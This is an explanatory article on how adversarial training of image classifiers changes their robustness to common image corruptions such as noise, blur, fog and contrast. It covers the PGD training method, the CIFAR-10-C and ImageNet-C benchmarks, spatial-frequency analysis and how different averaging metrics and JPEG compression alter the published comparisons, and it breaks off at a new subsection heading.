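# How adversarial training changes robustness to common image corruptions

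## Adversarial training, common corruptions and spatial frequency

Adversarial training trains an image classifier, a program that assigns labels to pictures, so that small changes designed to fool it do not change the label. Common corruptions are ordinary kinds of image degradation, such as sensor noise, poor focus, fog, low contrast and JPEG compression artefacts. Classifiers that do well on clean photographs make many mistakes under both kinds of change, and since the late 2010s researchers have studied whether adversarial training also protects against common corruptions. On small images, it makes classifiers better at handling random noise and most kinds of blur, but worse at handling fog and low contrast. Results on larger photographs are more mixed.

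### Adversarial examples and the size of a change

A computer stores a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels as 3,072 numbers, three brightness values for each pixel. Researchers usually scale these values to between 0 and 1, or leave them on the 0 to 255 scale of ordinary image files. An adversarial example is a picture whose numbers someone has changed slightly, in the direction worst for a particular classifier, so that the classifier gets it wrong. An attack is an algorithm that searches for such a change.

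"Slightly" needs a measure of size, which mathematicians call a norm. Two norms do most of the work in this field. For a change δ with entries δ₁, δ₂ and so on,

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|.$$

The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance. The ℓ∞ norm is the size of the largest change to any single value, however many other values change. Changing one value by 0.5 gives a size of 0.5 in both norms. Changing all 3,072 values by 0.01 gives an ℓ∞ size of only 0.01 but an ℓ2 size of about 0.55. The perturbation radius, written ε, is the largest size the attack may use, and it can be interpreted only if the norm is also given.

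Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, defined both kinds of robustness in terms of the error set, which is the set of images the classifier mislabels. Adversarial robustness is the probability that a clean test image lies farther than ε from the nearest point of the error set. Corruption robustness is the probability that a randomly corrupted image lies outside the error set. Adversarial robustness therefore depends on how close the nearest error is, while corruption robustness depends on how common errors are in a region that may be much farther away. Both definitions assume that altering the image doesn't change its correct label.

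### Adversarial training as a minimum over a maximum

The standard formulation comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big].$$

Here θ is the network's weights, x is an image, y is its correct label, and L is the loss, which grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label. The symbol 𝔼 means an average over the data. The maximum gives the loss under the most damaging change within the radius, and training looks for the weights that minimize the average of that loss. Without the maximum, the formula describes ordinary training, which produces a standard model.

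No formula gives the inner maximum for a neural network, so Mądry and colleagues searched for it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one small step:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

The gradient ∇ₓL shows whether raising each brightness value in the image would raise or lower the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction, and the attack moves every value by the step size α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then pulls any value outside the allowed range back into it.

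For CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32 pictures in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues used an ℓ∞ radius of 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, seven steps of size 2, and a random starting point within the radius. If a value was 100 in the original image, the attack can move it anywhere between 92 and 108. If the random start puts it at 107, a positive gradient moves it to 109 and the projection returns it to 108, while a negative gradient moves it to 105, which is already within the radius. The attack updates the other 3,071 values at the same time, then computes a new gradient. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, also require the altered image to stay within the valid brightness range. For an ℓ2 radius, the usual step follows the gradient itself, rescaled to a fixed length, and the projection shrinks the whole change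 if its total length exceeds ε.

After the last step, the training program updates the weights in the ordinary way, using the altered image with its original label. The next batch of images needs a new attack because the network has changed. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, implies that for smooth functions, updating the weights using the gradient at the true worst case also reduces the worst-case loss. Real networks are not smooth everywhere and PGD finds only an approximate worst case, so the theorem does not strictly apply. Mądry and colleagues still found that the loss on adversarial examples fell consistently during training.

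PGD could in principle miss a change to the image that raises the loss much more. To check, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly with no extreme outliers. This is decent evidence, though not proof, that other gradient-based searches would not do much better. A simpler version, the fast gradient sign method, needs less computation because it takes a single step of size ε. Networks trained against it sometimes resist it but remain highly vulnerable to PGD. Kireev and colleagues note that this problem goes away when ε is small enough.

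Gaussian augmentation is the natural comparison for adversarial training. It adds random noise to the training images instead of a worst-case change, so it doesn't require running an attack or computing extra gradients.

### How the benchmarks make their corruptions

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built the two test collections that nearly all of this research uses. CIFAR-10-C applies corruptions to the CIFAR-10 test images, and ImageNet-C applies them to the validation images of ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Each has 15 corruptions in four groups:

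- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom blur
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each of the 15 corruptions comes at five severities, making 75 corrupted versions of each test set. Hendrycks and Dietterich intended them only for testing and discouraged training on the same corruptions, because a network's performance on corruptions it was trained on is weak evidence of how it would handle unfamiliar ones.

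Four of the corruptions matter most for what follows. The software library YAMLE includes an adaptation of the benchmark's original code, with these settings from mildest to severest (brightness runs from 0 to 1):

| Corruption | Setting | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | standard deviation | 0.04, 0.06, 0.08, 0.09, 0.10 | 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26, 0.38 |
| Defocus blur | disk radius in pixels | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 1, 1.5 | 3, 4, 6, 8, 10 |
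| Fog | cloud strength | 0.2, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.5 | 1.5, 2, 2.5, 2.5, 3 |
| Contrast | contrast kept | 0.75, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.15 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 |

The severities do not match across the two collections. The worst Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C falls between the two mildest levels in ImageNet-C.

Gaussian noise adds an independent random number from a bell curve to every brightness value, then clips the results to between 0 and 1. Each change is small, but there are thousands of them. Ford and colleagues calculated that noise with standard deviation 0.1 typically moves a CIFAR-10 image an ℓ2 distance of about 5.5. An ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 allows an ℓ2 distance of at most about 1.7. Adversarial training at that radius therefore never uses images nearly as far from the originals as severely noisy ones, so it isn't obvious in advance that it should help against such noise.

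Defocus blur replaces each pixel with an average over a small disk around it. The disk covers a three-by-three block of pixels at the highest CIFAR-10-C severity and is about 20 pixels across at the highest ImageNet-C severity.

Fog starts from a random cloud pattern. An algorithm called diamond-square sets a few widely spaced points, fills in the midpoints with the average of their neighbours plus a random offset, and repeats this on finer and finer grids with smaller and smaller offsets. The result is broad light and dark patches with some fine wisps. If p is this pattern, scaled to run from 0 to 1, c the cloud strength and m the brightest value in the image, the foggy image is

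$$x_{\text{fog}} = (x + c\,p)\,\frac{m}{m+c}.$$

The fraction at the end keeps the sum within range by scaling down the original picture's pixel values along with the fog. At the most severe CIFAR-10-C setting, where m = 1 and c = 1.5, the picture keeps only 40% of its contrast, so fog in these benchmarks is partly a contrast corruption.

The contrast corruption itself moves every value towards the image's mean brightness in that colour channel:

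$$x_{\text{contrast}} = c\,(x - \bar{x}) + \bar{x}.$$

At c = 0.15, a value 0.4 above the mean ends up 0.06 above it. The operation is deterministic and, apart from rounding, loses no information, because anyone who knew c and the mean could undo it.

ImageNet-C scores measured on the published files should not be compared with scores measured on corruptions applied directly in memory. Hendrycks and Dietterich distribute ImageNet-C as lightly compressed JPEG files, so every image has some JPEG damage in addition to the named corruption. Ford and colleagues tested a network trained with Gaussian augmentation on both versions of the most severe Gaussian noise. Its accuracy was 57% in memory and 10% on the published files, although the two versions look almost the same to a person.

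### Two ways of averaging the errors

Write E(c,s) for a model's error rate on corruption c at severity s. Average corruption accuracy is one minus the plain average of these errors:

$$\text{average accuracy} = 1 - \frac{1}{75}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{c,s}.$$

This is the usual score on CIFAR-10-C. For ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich proposed the mean corruption error (mCE), which first divides the model's error on each corruption by that of AlexNet, an influential network from 2012:

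$$\text{mCE} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15} \frac{\sum_{s} E_{c,s}}{\sum_{s} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{c,s}}.$$

The division stops the hardest corruptions from dominating the average. People usually multiply the result by 100, so AlexNet scores 100 and lower is better. AlexNet's error on Gaussian noise, averaged over the severities, is 88.6% according to *VITA* (2022), a paper on data augmentation. Hendrycks and Dietterich gave ResNet-50, a widely used later network, a score of 80 on that corruption, or an error rate of about 71%. Its mCE over all 15 corruptions was 76.7, which is better than AlexNet's 100 but still means high error rates.

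A model can also get a poor mCE simply because it is worse on clean images, which matters for adversarial training because it usually lowers clean accuracy. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore defined a relative version that subtracts each model's clean error from its corruption error before dividing. ResNet-50 scored 105 on this measure, slightly worse than AlexNet, because corruption added more to its error rate, even though it made fewer mistakes overall.

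Seven of the 15 corruptions are types of noise or blur, so a method can improve either average and still make a model much less robust to fog and contrast.

### Images as sums of stripes

Pixels describe an image place by place. The Fourier transform describes the same image as a sum of wave patterns, and Fleet and Jepson (2005), in *Notes on Fourier Analysis*, define it as the record of how much of each frequency a signal contains. In two dimensions the waves are stripes, each set with its own direction and spacing. For a grey image of N by N pixels,

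$$F(k_x,k_y) = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{n_x=0}^{N-1}\sum_{n_y=0}^{N-1} x[n_x,n_y]\; e^{-2\pi i (k_x n_x + k_y n_y)/N},$$

where kₓ and k_y count the cycles across and down the picture. Few cycles mean a low spatial frequency (broad shading) and many cycles a high one (fine detail). F(0,0) is the mean brightness. The squared magnitude |F|² is the energy at a frequency, and the energies at all frequencies other than zero add up to the variance of the pixels.

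Three patches of four by four pixels illustrate the Fourier transform. In a flat patch with every pixel at 0.5, F(0,0) is the mean, 0.5, and every other coefficient is zero. A gradient patch in which each row reads 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 has the same mean, but 80% of the energy of its variation is at one cycle per patch, the lowest nonzero frequency. The other 20% is at two cycles, because the transform treats the patch as if it repeated, with a sudden jump from 0.8 back to 0.2 at each edge. A checkerboard of 0.2 and 0.8 also has a mean of 0.5, but all of its variation is in F(2,2), the highest frequency a four-by-four grid can hold.

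Photographs are much more like the gradient than the checkerboard, because neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object or background area and so have similar brightness. *On scale-invariant properties in natural images and their simulations* (2022) measured patches from a standard set of photographs and found that energy fell roughly as the inverse square of frequency, so doubling the frequency cut the energy per coefficient to about a quarter. If a 32-by-32 image followed that law exactly, about half of its variation would lie in the roughly 5% of coefficients with frequencies of four cycles per image or fewer.

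The pattern reflects the wide range of sizes of things in the world. Ruderman and Bialek, in *Statistics of Natural Images*, found that the statistics of pictures taken in the woods stay much the same when you zoom in or out. *Dead leaves and the dirty ground* (2012) tested mathematically whether objects blocking one another's view also play a part, using images built from randomly scattered shapes. Transparent shapes with a suitable spread of sizes reproduced the pattern, but opaque shapes of a single size did not, so the spread of sizes appears to be the cause.

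Corruptions can be analyzed the same way, by subtracting the clean image from the corrupted one and taking the transform of the difference. For contrast, the difference is (c − 1)(x − x̄), a faint negative of the photograph, so its energy is mostly at low frequencies, like the photograph's. For fog, the difference is a similar negative plus broad cloud. Gaussian noise spreads its energy evenly over all frequencies, so only about 5% of it falls in the band that holds half of a photograph's variation. Defocus blur mainly removes fine detail. It barely changes a slow gradient, but a three-by-three average shrinks the checkerboard's variation to a ninth.

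Yin, Lopes and colleagues (2019) measured these differences on CIFAR-10-C in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* and found that pattern. They use "high-frequency" and "low-frequency" relative to natural images, so noise counts as a high-frequency corruption even though its spectrum is flat.

### The puzzle of fog and contrast

Ford and colleagues argued in 2019 that errors in random noise and adversarial examples are "two manifestations of the same underlying phenomenon", and that improving one kind of robustness should therefore improve the other. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model handled noise and blur better than a standard model, but it did much worse on fog and contrast, losing about 30 percentage points of accuracy at the most severe contrast setting. Lowering contrast adds no noise and hides no part of the object, so it is hard to see why a network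 trained to withstand the most damaging small changes should do so badly on it.

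## Comparisons of standard and adversarially trained models

### One network on CIFAR-10-C

The most direct way to measure how adversarial training affects corruption robustness is to test standard and adversarially trained networks on the same corrupted images. Ford and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10-C in 2019, using the adversarially trained network that Mądry and colleagues had released. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five severities, with the corruptions ordered from the largest gain under adversarial training to the largest loss. The last column is for a network that Ford and colleagues trained with Gaussian noise augmentation, using standard deviations up to 0.1.

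| Corruption | Standard | Adversarial training | Change | Gaussian augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass blur | 51.1 | 80.2 | +29.1 | 79.6 |
| Shot noise | 59.3 | 82.8 | +23.5 | 91.8 |
| Speckle noise | 62.8 | 81.8 | +19.0 | 91.1 |
| Impulse noise | 53.3 | 68.8 | +15.5 | 81.5 |
| Pixelation | 74.0 | 85.3 | +11.3 | 89.0 |
| JPEG compression | 77.2 | 85.4 | +8.2 | 90.0 |
| Gaussian blur | 75.3 | 82.1 | +6.8 | 74.2 |
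| Zoom blur | 79.9 | 82.8 | +2.9 | 77.2 |
| Motion blur | 81.2 | 80.5 | −0.7 | 71.6 |
| Snow | 83.3 | 82.6 | −0.7 | 87.3 |
| Defocus blur | 85.5 | 83.5 | −2.0 | 80.0 |
| Elastic distortion | 84.8 | 81.8 | −3.0 | 82.2 |
| Brightness | 94.0 | 87.1 | −6.9 | 91.8 |
| Contrast | 92.2 | 77.0 | −15.2 | 58.9 |
| Fog | 90.4 | 72.7 | −17.7 | 71.5 |
| Average | 76.3 | 80.9 | +4.6 | 81.2 |

The list uses speckle noise and Gaussian blur instead of two of the usual fifteen corruptions, Gaussian noise and frost. Speckle noise is stronger where the picture is brighter. Both replacements are extra corruptions that Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied for checking models during development.

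Adversarial training helped on eight corruptions and hurt on seven, though four of the seven losses were three points or less. It helped on every kind of noise. Results on blur were mixed, with a very large gain on glass blur and slight losses on motion and defocus blur.

Most corruptions had little effect on the adversarially trained network's accuracy. It classified about 87% of clean images correctly, and it scored between 80% and just over 87% on twelve of the fifteen corruptions. The exceptions were impulse noise, contrast and fog. The standard network's scores ranged much more widely, from 51% on glass blur to 94% on brightness.

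Gaussian augmentation reached almost the same average as adversarial training. It did better on noise, as expected for a network trained on noise, but worse on all five kinds of blur. It lost about as much on fog and over twice as much on contrast. Since training with random noise also causes large losses on fog and contrast, the cause is probably not specific to worst-case changes.

The averages over severity also hide where the damage happens. Ford and colleagues gave the fog and contrast accuracies separately for each severity:

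| Severity | Contrast, standard | Contrast, adversarial training | Fog, standard | Fog, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.7 | 86.7 | 94.9 | 86.8 |
| 2 | 94.2 | 84.6 | 94.8 | 84.7 |
| 3 | 93.7 | 82.1 | 94.0 | 79.2 |
| 4 | 92.5 | 76.4 | 91.7 | 68.4 |
| 5 | 85.7 | 55.3 | 76.6 | 44.2 |

At the mildest fog and reduced-contrast settings, the two networks are about 8 points apart, roughly the same gap as on clean images. These mild corruptions therefore hurt the adversarially trained network hardly more than the standard one. The gap widens with each increase in severity and passes 30 points at the most severe setting.

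All of these figures describe a single adversarially trained network. Yin and colleagues published a CIFAR-10-C table later in 2019, and their figures for adversarial training match the ones above to within a tenth of a point on every corruption. The two papers almost certainly tested the same network, so the second does not independently replicate the first.

### Larger photographs

Ford and colleagues could not repeat the comparison on ImageNet because nobody had yet released an ImageNet network that withstood strong attacks well. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, an early version of their benchmark paper, had reported that tests on corrupted 32-by-32 images did not predict corruption robustness on larger ones, which already gave some reason to doubt that the CIFAR-10 results would carry over to ImageNet.

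By 2020 other groups had trained suitable networks. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, tested three of them on ImageNet-C. Two were residual networks with 50 and 152 layers, ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, whose makers had used ordinary ℓ∞ adversarial training. The third was an AlexNet with universal adversarial training, in which the attack looks for one change that fools the network on many images at once instead of a new change for each image. The table shows the average over all fifteen corruptions and a selection of the individual results, again as accuracy in per cent:

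| Corruption | ResNet-50, standard | ResNet-50, adversarial | ResNet-152, standard | ResNet-152, adversarial | AlexNet, standard | AlexNet, universal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 | 39.2 | 29.1 | 45.0 | 35.0 | 21.1 | 22.2 |
| Gaussian noise | 29.3 | 20.5 | 35.7 | 35.2 | 11.4 | 20.1 |
| Impulse noise | 23.8 | 12.4 | 29.6 | 24.8 | 7.7 | 16.2 |
| Defocus blur | 38.7 | 21.4 | 45.1 | 22.1 | 18.0 | 13.1 |
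| Glass blur | 26.8 | 30.8 | 32.8 | 31.7 | 17.4 | 21.6 |
| Snow | 32.5 | 24.4 | 38.7 | 42.0 | 13.3 | 13.8 |
| Fog | 45.8 | 5.8 | 49.1 | 4.6 | 18.1 | 4.3 |
| Brightness | 68.0 | 51.1 | 71.2 | 58.8 | 43.5 | 36.5 |
| Contrast | 39.1 | 7.8 | 42.8 | 9.3 | 14.7 | 4.8 |
| Pixelation | 44.8 | 53.4 | 50.5 | 54.1 | 28.2 | 42.3 |
| JPEG compression | 53.4 | 56.3 | 60.5 | 58.0 | 39.4 | 47.1 |

Fog and contrast are again the worst cases, with far larger losses than on CIFAR-10. Each of the three networks with some form of adversarial training classifies fewer than one in sixteen foggy images correctly. For each of the two ResNets, fog and contrast together account for about half of the total accuracy lost over the fifteen corruptions.

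The gain on noise, by contrast, did not extend to the ResNets. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 did worse than its standard counterpart on all three kinds of noise, while the ResNet-152 matched its counterpart on Gaussian and shot noise and did worse on impulse noise. Only the AlexNet gained, by about nine points on each kind. Its small rise in average accuracy comes entirely from noise, as its average on the other twelve corruptions fell from 23.9% to 23.1%. All three networks became less accurate on defocus blur and more accurate on pixelation.

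These pairs of models differ in more than adversarial training. The robust ResNet-152 had extra layers to remove noise from its internal signals, and different groups trained the networks by different methods. The benchmarks also differ, since most of the Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C is stronger than any in CIFAR-10-C. A method that helps against the weaker noise could therefore fail against the stronger noise. The perturbation radius used in training also affects the results.

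*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), which compared a large collection of ImageNet models, independently found that networks trained against PGD became less robust to low-frequency corruptions such as contrast.

Rusak and colleagues saw their results as contradicting both Ford and colleagues' CIFAR-10-C result and a finding by Hendrycks and Dietterich on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. Both Ford and Rusak cited the Tiny ImageNet finding as evidence that an adversarial defence raises accuracy on corrupted images, but the published experiment did not measure that accuracy. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested a network on Tiny ImageNet-P, a set of short sequences in which a picture changes slightly from frame to frame, for example by growing brighter. The network had been fine-tuned with adversarial logit pairing, which pushes a network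 to give similar outputs for an image and its adversarial version.

The main score on Tiny ImageNet-P is how often the predicted label changes within a sequence, and adversarial logit pairing cut that rate by 41%. A network could score perfectly by repeating the same wrong label, so the result is evidence of stability, not accuracy. The defence was also a poor example of adversarial robustness because, as Hendrycks and Dietterich acknowledged, other researchers soon found attacks that defeated it. Without this result, the early case for a general benefit rests mainly on the one CIFAR-10 network.

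### Why average accuracy can rise while mCE gets worse

Even for that network, whether adversarial training helped overall depends on the metric. Yin and colleagues reported that it raised average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 77.3% to 81.0% but worsened mean corruption error from 100 to 108, with both metrics computed from the same predictions.

Yin and colleagues divided by the errors of their own standard network instead of AlexNet's, which is why the standard network scores exactly 100. The arithmetic is easiest to see in three of the fifteen corruptions, with errors in per cent:

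| Corruption | Error, standard | Error, adversarial training | Change in points | Ratio of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 5.07 | 12.95 | +7.88 | 2.55 |
| Fog | 10.03 | 27.37 | +17.34 | 2.73 |
| Shot noise | 32.27 | 17.25 | −15.02 | 0.53 |

Average accuracy uses the changes in points, so the gain on shot noise is worth almost twice as much as the loss on brightness. The mCE uses the ratios. There the brightness result adds 1.55 to the total, and the shot noise result takes off only 0.47. In general, if E is the error averaged over severities,

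$$\text{mCE} = 1 + \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15} \frac{E_c^{\text{adv}} - E_c^{\text{std}}}{E_c^{\text{std}}}.$$

Each change in error is divided by the standard network's error on that corruption. A one-point change on brightness therefore counts more than six times as much as a one-point change on shot noise, because the standard network makes few mistakes on brightened images. Removing every error on a corruption can lower its ratio by at most 1, but adding errors can raise it by much more when the standard network's error is small.

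Brightness and fog are enough to reverse the result. Without them, the mean of the remaining thirteen ratios is 0.84, so the mCE would be 84, a clear improvement. The mCE also depends on which standard network is used for comparison. With the errors of Ford's standard network in the denominator, the same adversarially trained network has an mCE of about 114, mainly because Ford's network made so few errors on contrast.

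The usual ImageNet version of mCE is less sensitive to this, because AlexNet has high error on every corruption. Its average error is 56.5% on brightness and 89.4% on shot noise, so a percentage point of error on brightness counts only about 1.6 times as much as one on shot noise. mCEs from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet papers can therefore weight the same corruptions very differently.

Both scores are valid. Average accuracy is the share of answers that would be correct if all the corruptions were equally common. The mCE is closer to the factor by which errors typically multiply.

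### Allowing for lower clean accuracy

In Yin's table, adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy, from 96.3% to 87.3%, which by itself would make the network worse on corrupted images. Subtracting each network's accuracy on corrupted images from its own clean accuracy leaves the number of points that the corruption cost:

| Corruption | Points lost, standard | Points lost, adversarial training |
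|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| Fog | 6.3 | 14.6 |
| Contrast | 14.0 | 10.3 |
| Shot noise | 28.5 | 4.5 |
| Average of 15 | 19.0 | 6.3 |

Brightening the images barely lowers the adversarially trained network's accuracy, and its large brightness ratio in the mCE was entirely due to its lower clean accuracy. The fog loss shrinks from 17 points to about 8, but fog is still the only one of the fifteen corruptions that lowers the adversarially trained network's accuracy more than that of Yin's standard network. Subtracting clean error before calculating the mCE, as Hendrycks and Dietterich proposed, lowers it from 108 to about 44.

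The effect of adversarial training on robustness to reduced contrast is harder to judge, because it depends on which standard network is the baseline. Yin's standard network averaged 82.3% on reduced contrast and lost more accuracy than the adversarially trained one. Ford and colleagues' standard network averaged 92.2%. Its clean accuracy was about 95%, so it lost only about 3 points, compared with 10 for the adversarially trained network. The gap of about 10 points between the two standard networks is large, given that both are Wide ResNets trained on the same dataset. It may come from details of training or of how the software rescales the images. On CIFAR-10, then, the evidence that adversarial training does harm is firmer for fog than for reduced contrast.

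The same correction for clean accuracy changes the comparison on ImageNet. Rusak and colleagues measured clean accuracies of 75.2% for the standard ResNet-50 and 60.5% for the adversarially trained one. Gaussian noise lowers the standard network's accuracy by 45.9 points and the adversarially trained network's by 40.0, so by this measure adversarial training helped slightly against noise, even though the adversarially trained network was still less accurate on the noisy images. On the thirteen corruptions other than fog and contrast, the adversarially trained network is on average about 6 points behind, less than half its 15-point deficit on clean images.

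Subtracting the two accuracies also biases the comparison, because a network that starts at 60% has fewer correct answers to lose than one that starts at 75%. The images it already gets wrong may also be the ones that corruption would most easily cause a network to misclassify. Dividing corrupted accuracy by clean accuracy instead gives the share of its clean accuracy that each network keeps. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) used this kind of ratio to compare 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks with standard ones on photographs with unusual backgrounds and viewpoints, and found that the adversarially trained networks kept a smaller share.

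For Rusak's ResNet-50, dividing corrupted accuracy by clean accuracy and subtracting it from clean accuracy give conflicting results on noise. By division, adversarial training looks slightly harmful under Gaussian noise, where the standard network keeps 39% of its clean accuracy and the adversarially trained one keeps 34%. Neither method's result supports a strong conclusion. Both methods show large losses from adversarial training on fog and contrast. The share of clean accuracy kept falls from 61% to 10% on fog and from 52% to 13% on contrast.

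Someone choosing a classifier for a foggy road needs the uncorrected accuracy, because errors due to lower clean accuracy matter to them too. The corrected figures are more useful for working out whether adversarial training changes how a network responds to fog.

### The effect of saving images as JPEG files

CIFAR-10-C comes as uncompressed arrays, so the CIFAR-10 results above contain no accidental compression damage. On ImageNet-C, the JPEG compression of the published files affects some networks much more than others. The comparison by Ford and colleagues of those files with corruptions applied in memory covered two networks of the Inception v3 design, one standard and one trained with Gaussian augmentation. Averaged over severity, the accuracies were:

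| Corruption | Standard, in memory | Noise-trained, in memory | Standard, JPEG files | Noise-trained, JPEG files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 40.3 | 67.5 | 36.6 | 40.3 |
| Fog | 60.0 | 54.0 | 52.4 | 52.3 |
| Contrast | 45.2 | 39.0 | 35.9 | 35.8 |

When the corruptions are applied in memory, the network trained with Gaussian augmentation scores about six points lower than the standard network on both fog and contrast. On the published JPEG files, the two networks are level. For fog, this is because compression lowers the standard network's score by 7.6 points and the noise-trained network's by only 1.7, not because the noise-trained network handles fog any better. Anyone who looked only at averages from the published files would conclude that Gaussian augmentation did no harm on fog or contrast.

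Gaussian augmentation improves results on Gaussian noise by 27 points when the noise is added in memory, but by less than 4 points when the images are loaded from JPEG files. The network had learned to ignore noise that is independent in each pixel, and JPEG compression changes the structure of that noise.

Rusak and colleagues used the JPEG files, which Hendrycks and Dietterich recommend for comparability between groups. How compression affected their comparison is partly guesswork, because Ford's test involved Gaussian augmentation, not adversarial training. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 that Rusak and colleagues tested does tolerate compression better than the standard network. Its accuracy falls from 60.5% on clean images to 56.3% on the benchmark's JPEG corruption, while the standard network's falls from 75.2% to 53.4%. The extra compression on the foggy images therefore probably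 hurt the standard network more. If so, the true losses from adversarial training on fog and contrast are at least as large as reported.

Compression could have hidden a benefit on noise, but something else must also be involved. Rusak and colleagues also fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on Gaussian noise, and it reached 58% accuracy on the compressed Gaussian noise images, twice the standard network's 29%. Large gains are therefore possible on these files, but the adversarially trained ResNet-50 did not show one. Testing the same adversarially trained networks on uncompressed noise would take little compute and would show how much of the discrepancy with CIFAR-10 is due to the file format.

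### Results since 2020

More recent comparisons cover a wider range of networks, but several give only an average over corruptions. *Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks* (Shah and Raj, 2023) compares its own method, which blurs the edges of an image to imitate human peripheral vision, with an adversarially trained network. The ℓ∞ radius in adversarial training was 0.008, about 2 on the 0 to 255 scale and a quarter of the radius used for the CIFAR-10 network. The 17 corruptions tested include fog and contrast but not Gaussian noise or Gaussian blur.

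| Dataset | Network | Clean | Under attack | Common corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Standard | 70.3 | 0.1 | 33.6 |
| ImageNet | Adversarially trained | 61.3 | 43.5 | 34.2 |
| Ecoset | Standard | 71.2 | 0.8 | 39.4 |
| Ecoset | Adversarially trained | 61.1 | 47.5 | 38.5 |

Ecoset contains about 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories. On both ImageNet and Ecoset, adversarial training made a large difference to accuracy under attack but changed average accuracy under common corruptions by less than a point. Differences this small don't mean much, because the corruption tests used only about 2,000 photographs from ImageNet and 2,800 from Ecoset. Adversarial training on large photographs therefore does not always cause the ten-point drop that Rusak and colleagues found. The smaller radius may partly explain the different result, although the networks and the corruptions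 tested also differed.

Shah and Raj concluded that the robustness from adversarial training does not generalize well. This fairly describes final accuracy, and their own blurring method did better, at 39.0% on ImageNet. But the adversarially trained ImageNet network started nine points below the standard network and matched it on corrupted images, so the corruptions lowered its accuracy by about 27 points, compared with 37 for the standard network. As in the older results, whether adversarial training appears to help depends on whether one measures final accuracy or the drop in accuracy.

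*Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025) is typical in reporting only averages. It compares several forms of adversarial training on CIFAR-10-C, and its proposed method beats ordinary adversarial training by 0.57% on average over 19 corruptions. An average gain this small doesn't show whether the method did better or worse on any particular corruption, since the network that Ford and colleagues tested gained eight times as much on average but did much worse on fog.

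*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) compares whole models more carefully. This public benchmark has evaluated more than 120 models and has separate leaderboards for ℓ∞ attacks, ℓ2 attacks and common corruptions. The separation at least avoids treating a high rank against attacks as a sign of corruption robustness.

*A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) uses the word "adversarial" more loosely. It studies vision transformers, networks that divide an image into patches and process the patches together. The "adversarially trained" models were fine-tuned on images with Gaussian blur or Gaussian noise, without an attack to find the worst-case change. Fine-tuning on either corruption helped with that corruption but made minimal or no difference on the other. Accuracy on clean ImageNet images hardly changed. These results are relevant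 to augmentation with corruptions, but they cannot show whether worst-case training has the same effects in transformers as in older convolutional networks.

*Robust NAS under adversarial training* (2024) tested 6,466 small, adversarially trained architectures on CIFAR-10-C. Neural architecture search (NAS) is the automated search for good network designs. The networks performed well at the lowest corruption severity, but at the highest they performed poorly on fog and contrast. This extends the 2019 finding from one network to thousands.

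The study also ranked the architectures by accuracy under attack and compared that ranking with their rankings on each corruption at the highest severity. It used Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The correlation was positive and fairly high for every corruption except contrast; for fog, for example, it was about 0.92. For contrast it was about −0.56, so the architectures that resisted attacks best tended to be among the worst on low-contrast images.

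The fog figure does not show that adversarial training helps with fog, because the comparison included no standard networks. A better architecture may be better at almost everything, including fog, even though fog reduces the accuracy of all the networks compared to some degree. The negative figure for contrast is harder to explain this way. Fog and low contrast seem similar, since fog in these benchmarks also reduces contrast and both corruptions mostly change low spatial frequencies. Yet the adversarially trained designs that do relatively well on one tend to do relatively badly on the other.

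## Experiments that vary how the model is trained

Comparing networks from different research groups can't show which part of the training causes the losses on fog and contrast. A better test changes one part of the training and keeps the network and the data fixed. In 2021, Kireev and colleagues ran the most thorough set of these experiments. They first varied the perturbation radius, because earlier studies of common corruptions had tested publicly available models trained at whatever radius their makers had chosen.

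### Changing the perturbation radius

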